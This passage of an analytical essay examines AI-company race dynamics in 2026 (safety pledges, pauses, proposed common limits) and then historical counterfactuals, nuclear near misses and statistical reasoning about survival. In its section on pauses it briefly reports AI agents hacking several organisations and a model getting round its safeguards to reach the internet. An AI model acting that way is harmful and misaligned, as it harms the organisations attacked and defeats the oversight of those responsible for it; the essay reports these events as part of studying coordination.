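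Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued more generally in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Robert Wiblin, that technology creates new options and that military and economic competition pushes people to take them. For example, Japan limited its technology for centuries, until an American squadron with steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan was transforming itself to catch up. Critch's story of the automated companies relies on the same mechanism. Dafoe did not conclude that people are powerless, but he warned that those who try to shape history should put their effort where the system won't simply counteract it.

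Japan had restrained itself alone, however, so its fate shows the danger of unilateral restraint but is little evidence about joint restraint. Dafoe's argument could also become impossible to refute if people call every abandoned technology worthless and every adopted one irresistible. Testing it would require judging a technology's value before knowing whether anyone developed it. Nuclear weapons are a useful check because hardly anyone doubts their military value. Several rich countries that could build them have not done so, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. A defender of Dafoe's view would answer that many of these countries have American protection, which makes a bomb of their own less valuable.

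### The AI companies in 2026

Of these cases, only nuclear weapons at their worst combine an enormous prize with harm to everyone and poor means of checking compliance. Evidence from the behaviour of the AI companies themselves depends much less on analogy.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader whose rivals can see its position takes only as much safety precaution as its lead allows. A pessimist would count the change as a defection, while an optimist could say that the old pledge had committed Anthropic to the sucker's payoff and should not have been believed.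 But a company that makes restraint depend on its own lead gives a close rival little reason to restrain itself in return.

Many statements in favour of slowing down appeared in the months that followed. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for slower development to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". A comment in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* called this a little vague and suggested using the time to research how models work internally and to give independent auditors practice overseeing the companies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

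Talk like this can help in a stag hunt if it makes each company more confident in the others. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that when T is greater than P, a party gains from its rival's restraint even if it intends to race. It has a reason to call for restraint whatever it plans to do, so its rivals have a reason to discount what it says. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, similarly found that few people outside the industry trusted either the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them.

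### Pauses after incidents

The companies also stopped some of their work. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these alongside similar incidents at Meta and Google. OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then did the same. In September OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

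Shah predicted in 2020 that engineers would respond to warning shots, and they did. Shlegeris predicted that a company that held back would rank lower in profits, but the pauses were too short and too partial to test that.

Almost every model of coordination would predict a pause after an incident. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a company whose AI agents are breaking into other companies faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and repair the fault. Anthropic had just discovered incidents of its own when it paused, so its pause may not have been a response to another company's restraint.

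Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time in a stag hunt and 80% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so someone who began with even odds between the two models would end at 53% for the stag hunt. A costly pause without any incident would be stronger evidence. If the probability of that pause were 30% in a stag hunt and 10% in a prisoner's dilemma, the ratio would be 3, and the same person would end at 75%.

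How a pause ends could also be informative. A company that resumes as soon as it has fixed its own fault has shown only that it wants to avoid such faults. If it resumes because its rivals refused to join the pause, that would suggest a stag hunt. If it stays paused without them, restraint is probably in its interest whatever they do.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that was closer to the informative kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few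 months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasted Anthropic's delay with OpenAI's in September, which had followed a security failure.

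Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since nobody outside had seen the November date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and the post accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new models ten days before the listing, so the products that earned money arrived on time.

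This weakens the evidence. The invented probabilities of a genuine, costly pause were 30% in a stag hunt and 10% in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company that isn't making such a pause would still announce one 20% of the time, perhaps by relabelling an ordinary slip in its schedule, the chance of seeing an announcement is 44% in a stag hunt (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 28% in a prisoner's dilemma (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.6, so an announcement moves even odds only to a 61% chance of a stag hunt. The delay could also be in Anthropic's interest whatever its rivals do, since better security stops them from stealing its models.

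Amodei's explanation is that a company can benefit from behaving responsibly. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, it raises the payoff for a company that shows restraint alone, but only for practices that recruits or customers notice and value. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race.

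### Offers of joint limits

An offer of joint restraint is a better test of the models of coordination than a pause by one company. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well an AI model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). OpenAI published its own figures, although it said this gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

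Twelve days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic "in kind". Players who condition their behaviour on each other would exchange disclosures in this way, but the exchange is still a long way from stopping. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know each other's positions can race harder, so the disclosures help only if limits follow.

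The proposed limits remain vague. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that the companies' figures are not comparable because each company cuts text into pieces of a different size. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,200. If one company divides the passage into 1,200 pieces and the other into 1,600, their errors per piece are 1.0 and 0.75. A rule against going below 0.8 would stop the second company but not the first. Kaplan added that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they can do.

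Inspection might be possible by other means. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log every task their chips perform and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They argued that companies could cheat the basic scheme, but that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators, though thezvi observed that companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

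### Governments, and a question for Amodei

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with the American government in September, commits them to less. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sign it as readily as companies in a stag hunt, and the six, like the biologists at Asilomar, may hope to prevent stricter rules.

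The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would set up a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to share methods of testing models. These plans resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 more than the nuclear test ban of the same year. Two countries determined to race still gain from avoiding a misunderstanding, so we should expect them to set up a hotline even in a deadlock.

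Amodei wrote that a full pause was both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. thezvi wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would be better evidence about which model of coordination fits than most of what happened in 2026. If only the first reason matters to Amodei, he would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If the other two reasons are enough on their own, he would carry on even if China stopped, and the game over a complete halt is a deadlock. He could still want everyone to slow down, which would need to be modelled as a different game.

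Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposed using a pause to answer a similar question about China. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China did not slow down at all, a three-month pause would use up between a quarter and a half of a lead that size.

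## Judging what would have happened otherwise

Judging how much Anthropic's delay changed requires knowing the schedule it would otherwise have kept, and every lesson from history depends on a similar unknown. Saying that a treaty worked means claiming that things would have gone worse without it, and saying "we were lucky" means claiming that they could easily have gone worse. Both are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Shah was right that nuclear war never happened, but this is reassuring only if war was unlikely in the first place.

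Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but we can be much more confident about some counterfactuals than others. Econlib (2015) gives the example of Julius Caesar. If he had not been assassinated in 44 BC, he would very likely have stayed in power for another five or ten years, but we can only guess whether the Roman Empire would then have lasted longer.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

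In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual claims. The first is clarity. An author should "specify and circumscribe" both the antecedent (the supposed change) and the consequent (its supposed result), in the wording discussed in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). For example, "If the superpowers had been less careful, there would have been a disaster" specifies neither what the superpowers would have done differently nor what disaster would have followed.

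The antecedent should also alter as few known facts as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin called the minimal-rewrite rule. And it must be compatible with the reasons for expecting the consequent. The claim that Kennedy would have backed down over Cuba in 1962 if the United States had lacked nuclear weapons may fail this second requirement. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly because it had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States than the United States had that could reach the Soviet Union, so without American weapons the crisis might not have happened.

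Two more criteria require the reasoning to fit established theory and statistics. Finally, the reasoning should have implications that researchers can check against real events. For example, if a war nearly happened because officers always act on their instruments' warnings, other officers should have acted on them in other false alarms.

A drawback of the minimal-rewrite rule is that it favours stories in which accidents decide what happens, because it is easier to change which officer was on duty than to change the rivalry between two superpowers. A historian who believes in deeper causes can reply that the same rivalry would have produced a war, or prevented one, in some other way.

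### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges would mean, but the message had not reached the submarine's crew.

Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, described what followed in a 2002 memoir. Men were fainting from the heat and foul air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied for firing. He then got his anger under control, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

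In the popular version of the story, the three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov described a consultation but did not say that anyone had a casting vote. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. He thought the captain could easily have taken this for war and dived. In the *Journal of Strategic Studies* (2005), the historian Svetlana Savranskaya compared the submariners' recollections and found that they conflicted on important points, including whether Savitsky ever gave the order.

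The usual counterfactual is that without Arkhipov there would have been a nuclear war. Its antecedent does well by the minimal-rewrite rule, since four submarines had sailed together and Arkhipov could have been on any of them. The consequent needs several further steps:

- Savitsky would have had to mean his order. This is disputed.
- Nobody else could have stopped him. Maslennikov might have, and the formal rules required Moscow's permission to fire, though some captains remembered looser spoken instructions. The submarine's batteries were also nearly flat, which was a strong reason to surface whoever was on board.
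- The torpedo would have had to work and hit something. Historians argue least about this step.
- The United States would have had to respond in a way that led to general nuclear war. This is perhaps the hardest step to judge.

Kennedy's behaviour that day is some evidence that the United States might have responded with restraint. A Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and Kennedy held back the retaliation his advisers had planned for such a case. But losing the crew of one or more destroyers would have meant many more deaths, and American bombers were on their highest alert of the Cold War.

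Small disagreements about each step can multiply into a large disagreement about the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that one historian sees a 50% chance that Savitsky intended to fire, a 50% chance that nobody else would have stopped him, an 80% chance that the torpedo would have worked, and a 50% chance that its use would have escalated to war. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps had happened. This puts the chance of war without Arkhipov at 10%. A colleague who agrees about the torpedo but gives each of the other steps 20% arrives at 0.64%. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of at most 2.5, but their answers differ by a factor of nearly 16, even though both may agree that the incident was a near miss.

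### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov later told David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*, in an account published in 1999, that he had a funny feeling in his gut, distrusted the system, and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

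One clear counterfactual that changes little else about history is that another officer was on duty and reported an attack. Petrov thought this likely because his colleagues were career soldiers used to following orders, while he had trained as an engineer. That is one man's opinion of his colleagues, but it is plausible.

A war would have required more than a mistaken report, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the report and pass it up to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, or whoever was acting for him, and the leadership would then have had to order a launch. Ground radars could have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, when the missiles rose above the horizon. Since there were no missiles, the radars would have continued to show nothing. The main dispute is therefore whether Soviet leaders would have launched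 on the satellite warning alone.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command systems, thought Soviet leaders might well have ordered a launch in response to the satellite warning. He believed the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to answer one very quickly. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the system was built to wait for radar confirmation, and that a satellite warning by itself would not have led to an order to fire.

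If Podvig is right, Soviet procedures and exercises from the period should show commanders waiting for the radars. An incident in 1995 gives his view a little support. Russian radars flagged a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile, the alarm reached President Yeltsin, and he waited. But relations with the United States were much better by then, so someone who agrees with Blair could reasonably discount it.

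The cases of Arkhipov and Petrov differ in how much more had to go wrong to cause a nuclear explosion, though writers often pair them as men who saved the world. In Arkhipov's case, if Orlov was right, a single furious captain with a working weapon could have caused one within minutes. A mistake by Petrov would have had to go unnoticed by several more people and undetected by a second set of instruments.

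### Would the chemicals have gone anyway?

Successes also need to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Nearly everyone credits the Montreal Protocol with saving the ozone layer, and in 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues used an atmospheric model to estimate what the treaty had prevented. In their simulation, production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year, and the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

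This carefully answers the question of what unlimited CFCs would do to the atmosphere. As an account of a world without the treaty, however, it badly breaks the minimal-rewrite rule, because it requires governments, companies and customers to watch the ozone layer disappear for decades and do nothing. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, years before the treaty. A counterfactual that changes less of the record would have the negotiators leave Montreal in September 1987 without an agreement.

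There is a good case that rich countries would have acted without the treaty. American regulators were under legal pressure to decide whether to restrict CFCs further. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone losses were worse than expected, DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied how much countries had cut emissions in the late 1980s, and concluded that the treaty largely required only what they were willing to do voluntarily. But some of those countries may have cut early because they expected the treaty.

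The reasoning in a counterfactual must be compatible with its antecedent, so someone who removes the treaty can't simply keep the substitutes, as the sceptic's favourite argument does when it says that companies already had them. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021), Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles about substitutes with those about other hazardous chemicals that the treaty did not cover. Work on the substitutes increased sharply after 1987 relative to the comparison group, which suggests that the treaty caused much of it, though the threat of American regulation might have caused some of the same research.

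The treaty probably mattered most in poorer countries. China and India joined only after the rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for replacing CFCs, which were a cheap and familiar technology. Suppose poorer countries had used 15% of the world's CFCs in 1987 and their use had grown by 7% a year, while rich countries stopped entirely. World use would have returned to its 1987 level in about 28 years. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows how a phase-out in rich countries alone could have delayed the problem by a few decades without solving it.

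We can also check whether the substitutes would have replaced the banned chemicals without a ban. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and the banned gas from eastern China appeared when substitutes had been on sale for years. Nobody would have gone back to the banned chemicals if the substitutes had been better or cheaper for every use.

Without the treaty, rich countries would probably have stopped using most CFCs some years later than they did, and poorer countries would have used far more of them for far longer.

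Shah and Shlegeris treated their 30% chance of cheap, effective AI alignment as though coordination would begin only after researchers had succeeded or failed. But if a credible threat of regulation leads companies to look for substitutes, that 30% depends partly on coordination.

### How experts judge close calls

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock later reported two studies of how professional analysts of world politics judge such questions. In one, he measured their theoretical views and their preference for simple, settled explanations, then asked how plausible they found claims that history had nearly gone another way. Experts tended to reject a close call if it undermined their theory, and this tendency was stronger among those who liked settled explanations. Someone who thought nuclear deterrence was reliable, for example, would be reluctant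 to accept that the Cold War had nearly become an open war.

The other study used forecasts that experts had made years earlier, on questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power and whether Quebec would leave Canada. These forecasts were poor. In a related 1999 article, Tetlock reported that experts who had been at least 80% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Experts who had been wrong were much more inclined than those who had been right to say that events had nearly gone the other way. For example, those who had expected Soviet hardliners to hold on could point to the attempted coup of August 1991.

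Some of these excuses were good. Quebec voted to stay in Canada in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so a forecaster who had expected it to leave was almost right. It can also be reasonable to doubt a close call that contradicts one's theory. An expert with strong independent evidence that deterrence works should want better evidence than one man's memoir before accepting that it nearly failed. The difference between experts who were right and experts who were wrong is more worrying, because a close result should reduce confidence in a successful forecast as much as it excuses a failed one.

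Experts who were more open to alternatives were more prone to a different mistake, giving an outcome a higher total probability when they judged its types separately. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found this when they asked experts how likely it had been at various points that the Cuban missile crisis would end peacefully or violently. Some had to divide the violent endings into types, such as local or wider fighting, and conventional or nuclear weapons. They gave violence a higher total probability than experts who considered it as a whole, and the probabilities of all the possible endings could add up to more than 100%. Hypothetically, someone who gives all violent endings together 10% might give six particular ones 4% each, for a total of 24%.

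A list of the steps to war, like the one for B-59, can instead make war seem less likely than it was. Each additional step lowers the probability of that particular path, and it is easy to forget the other paths.

People who start with the same view can end up disagreeing if they are selective about which close calls they accept as evidence. Suppose two experts both start with even odds that governments are bad at controlling dangerous technology. Accepting a particular near miss as evidence would triple those odds, and accepting a successful treaty would divide them by three. An expert who accepts both is back at even odds. If one accepts only the near miss and the other only the treaty, they end at 75% and 25%, and each can cite history in support. Shah and Shlegeris did something like this with nuclear weapons, when Shah pointed to the absence of war and Shlegeris to secret threats. We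 can't tell from the podcast whether their theories shaped their choice of evidence or the evidence shaped their theories.

### What documents can settle

Econlib argues that Tetlock's work does not prove that experts know nothing, because his findings of overconfidence concern topics on which experts disagree. Documents can sometimes resolve such disagreements by showing whether the factual claims behind a counterfactual are true, though they never show what would have happened.

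One example is the question of what would have happened if the United States had invaded Cuba during the missile crisis. American planners did not know whether Soviet forces on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. At a conference in Havana in 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed that they did, and said that the local commander had been free to use them against an invasion. Soviet records later confirmed that there were nearly a hundred such warheads. But they also showed that Moscow had drafted but not signed an order giving the commander this freedom, and that on 27 October it had forbidden him to use nuclear weapons without permission. So an invasion would have faced a nuclear danger that the planners had not counted on, but a nuclear response would have required either Moscow's approval or disobedience, and historians can still argue about how likely those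 were.

Documents help less if experts judge them by whether they like what the documents say. Tetlock tested this too, by asking specialists to assess imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin archives. The specialists were more critical of the research behind a discovery when its findings contradicted their own views of Soviet history.

One remedy, proposed in *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), is for historians to state what they expect closed archives to contain, how confident they are and why, before the documents appear. The paper calls this "retrodiction" and distinguishes it from counterfactual reasoning because it concerns what actually happened. One example is Britain's debt to the United States after the First World War. At least one historian had concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt effectively ended the issue in 1940, but British and American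 archives later showed that the unpaid debt went on causing tension for decades.

Gill and colleagues also suggest that scholars with rival interpretations agree in advance on what would count as a test. Followers of Blair and Podvig could do this for 1983. Suppose Blair's followers, who think the Soviet Union would have launched on a satellite warning alone, give an 80% chance that its command exercises included such launches, and Podvig's followers give 20%. By these estimates, records showing such launches would favour Blair's view by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and records showing that commanders always waited for the radars would favour Podvig's by the same ratio.

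Historians have no track record at this yet. Gill and colleagues propose tournaments in which organisers who have seen newly released documents ask historians to predict their contents, but report no results. They also warn that wars have destroyed some records and that some people never wrote much down. For B-59, the American ships' logs can confirm when the destroyers dropped their charges and when the submarine surfaced. The evidence for what Savitsky said below deck is the memories of a few men, and Arkhipov died in 1998.

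## What can be inferred from a catastrophe that never happened

Historians may never settle how close B-59 or the 1983 false alarm came to causing a war, but Shah's optimism about nuclear weapons doesn't depend on any single incident. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that close calls had happened several times a year for many decades. If they had all been close, surviving them would have taken a coincidence he found "totally implausible". He concluded that they were less close than they look.

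Shlegeris changed the subject on the podcast but returned to the argument three months later. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020), which he posted under his first name, is an imagined conversation with an optimist. The optimist asks what the two of them could have bet on at the end of the Second World War, such as how many nuclear weapons countries would fire in anger over the next fifty years. Countries fired none, and Shlegeris admits he would have lost money on that bet. He says he would have won most of the others, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine.

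Shlegeris thinks he might have given a 30% chance to no weapon being fired. He also imagines several reckless acts to which he would have given 30% and the optimist only 5%. If the optimist would have given 90% to no weapon being fired, the peace favours the optimist by 3 to 1. Each reckless act favours Shlegeris by 6 to 1, so two of them combined with the peace favour him by 12 to 1. However, the result depends on which bets are counted. Davidmanheim commented that Shlegeris would also have lost bets against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, international inspections, and South Africa's decision to give up its bombs.

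The bets also test different claims. An optimist can accept that people are reckless and still think that something usually prevents recklessness from ending in disaster. Shah, who mostly endorsed the optimist's side, argued in the comments that there is probably "some filter that prevents really bad failures from being likely", even if nobody knows what it is. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested one possibility. Under deterrence, a country wants to look ready to fire without wanting to fire, so governments may have deliberately exaggerated the danger in some of the frightening stories.

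Shah said he would conclude that the filter was much weaker than he had thought if COVID-19 turned out to be a failure of biosecurity. He applied the argument mainly to accidents, because nearly everybody wants to prevent an accident but somebody may want a war. No filter stopped the Second World War, which killed about 2% of humanity. The 1983 false alarm fits his argument better than the Cuban missile crisis, because the crisis began with deliberate moves by both sides.

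### What eighty close calls would show

Shah gave no count of the close calls. Suppose there were 80 independent ones, two a year for forty years. If each carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. If each carried a 1% chance, it was 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Avoiding war was therefore about 2,000 times as likely under the 1% figure. Someone who initially thought the 10% figure was 100 times as likely to be right as the 1% figure would now think the 1% figure was about 20 times as likely.

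A comment on *Nuclear war anthropics* makes the same point by supposing that each close call has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Luck is a good explanation for surviving one close call, which would happen 75% of the time, but we would survive ten only about 6% of the time.

The calculation is a strong argument against the view that each close call carried a serious risk of war, but it is much less reassuring about the Cold War as a whole. If each of 80 close calls had a 1% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war was 55%. If close calls were the only route to war, a risk of only 1.5% per call would give Shlegeris's 30% chance of no weapon being fired. He can therefore accept Shah's reasoning and still believe that the world was lucky. Survival also doesn't show that the risk was much lower than 1%, because the chance of survival at 0.1% per call is 92%, only about twice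 as high as at 1%.

These figures change greatly if the calls were not independent. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, argues against treating nuclear near misses as one-off freak accidents. Suppose the 80 calls came from ten crises, and all the calls in a crisis would have ended the same way because the same tense leaders were relying on the same equipment. There would then be only ten independent trials. The world would survive all ten 35% of the time if each crisis carried a 10% chance of war, and 90% of the time if each carried a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2,000 to 2.6.

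The risk may also have changed over time. If the first ten close calls each carried a 10% chance of war, and governments then fixed so many faults that the other 70 carried 0.1% each, the chance of surviving all 80 was about 33%. A very dangerous start to the nuclear age therefore fits the record nearly as well as a steady 1% risk per close call. The title of *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* expresses a hopeful view of the trend, though one of the paper's readers disagreed.

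That post also shows why people dispute the number. It compares six known American cases with none from seven other nuclear states, including China, India and Pakistan, and finds such a lopsided record hard to believe. Secrecy is a likelier explanation than perfect safety. Other lists are longer because they count something else. According to *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings*, the Pentagon recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", a term that covers accidental launches and detonations as well as lost or stolen weapons. Many of these don't belong in the calculation, since a bomb at the bottom of a swamp is not a step towards war. But the choice of number makes an enormous difference:

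| Independent close calls | Chance of survival at 10% each | Chance of survival at 1% each | Likelihood ratio for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 72% | 21 |
| 80 | 0.02% | 45% | 2,000 |

Researchers also define a near miss differently. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* lists several definitions. One requires that somebody broke a safety rule and somebody took emergency measures. Another counts any event that the people involved thought was very dangerous, although they may have been wrong and may also have missed real dangers. A third counts events in which some, but not all, of the causes of a catastrophe coincided.

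The more broadly a close call is defined, the more calls there are and the lower their average risk. Eighty calls at 1% each give a 45% chance of survival, and eight at 10% each give 43%. So people can disagree by a factor of ten about the average risk of a close call and still roughly agree about how dangerous the Cold War was.

### Counting years instead

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century, avoids having to decide what counts as a close call. It assumes that an event has the same unknown probability, p, in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, high values of p have become much less likely than low ones. The chance that it happens in the next trial is the average of the remaining values, weighted by how likely each now is:

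∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

If each year since 1945 counts as a trial, there have been n = 81 trials without a nuclear war, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 83 chance, or about 1.2%, of one in the next year. The estimate stays above zero because a real danger often goes many years without causing a catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war. The rule also implies that the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1), which comes to about 50% for the next 81 years.

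Counting months instead of years hardly changes the result. The prior, or starting assumption about p, matters more. If every value of p is equally likely, the chance of nuclear war in the first year is 50%, which few people would have believed. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior instead, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It roughly halves the current estimate, to 0.6%. Someone who knew more about the governments involved could reasonably choose a different prior and get a lower or higher estimate.

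The rule's assumption that p never changes is harder to defend. Ryan_b, a commenter on Buck's post, thought that groups coordinate well when they first form and then get worse at it, and mentioned cheating scandals in the American nuclear force and the collapse of arms control agreements. If that is right, the early decades are a poor guide and 1.2% may be too low, though it may be too high if governments have learned from their mistakes.

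### Competition as a survivor's argument

Shah used a similar inference in the comments on Bergal's post, this time about harm that nobody intends. He imagined that everyone had a somewhat superintelligent AI assistant that was really trying to help, and leaned towards thinking things would turn out well. One worry about such a world is that competition could reward people for giving up things they care about until little of value remained. Shah replied that such selection pressure has existed for a long time without causing an existential catastrophe, so by default it won't cause one.

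He acknowledged that this could be wrong, because AI might speed up change so much that people could not adapt in time. He considered this more plausible than the other dangers he had listed, but pointed out that it had not happened in the Industrial Revolution. That is only one case, though, and a transition of that size would still go well four times out of five if it had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

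The commenter he was answering had already raised a related objection. That commenter had sent him two articles, one of which discussed tyranny in Maoist China, and asked what would have happened if the people involved could have used AI to bind themselves to a course of action or to alter minds. China changed direction after Mao died. If a ruler could fix his successors' aims in advance, past recoveries from mistakes would be much weaker evidence about the future.

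Critch's story of the automated companies, published later, suggests another difference. The winners of past competition still needed human workers, soldiers and customers, which limited how badly they could treat people. Competition has destroyed particular societies and species many times, but humanity as a whole may have survived because competitors needed people. If AI ends that need, humanity may lose this protection.

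The strength of Shah's argument also depends on when the record starts. Under the rule of succession, 200,000 years of human competition imply a 0.05% chance of catastrophe in the next century. If only the 226 years of industrial competition since 1800 count, the chance is 31%. If only competition between companies that can do without people counts, there is no record, and the rule gives a 99% chance, which shows that it is useless without data.

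### The anthropic shadow

Vaniver, another commenter on Buck's post, objected that if almost everyone had died, he would probably have died too and so could not notice. This is an observation selection effect. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, however likely it was, so at first sight we can infer nothing from the absence of one in our past.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper, *Anthropic Shadow*. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from the geological record. Suppose a hazard strikes in some period with probability P and, if it does, leaves observers with probability Q. Among the histories that contain observers, the share in which it struck is

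PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 20% and Q is 10%, this probability is 2.4%, so an observer who estimated the hazard from the record alone would underestimate it about eightfold. As Q approaches zero, the record shows almost no catastrophes, whatever the value of P.

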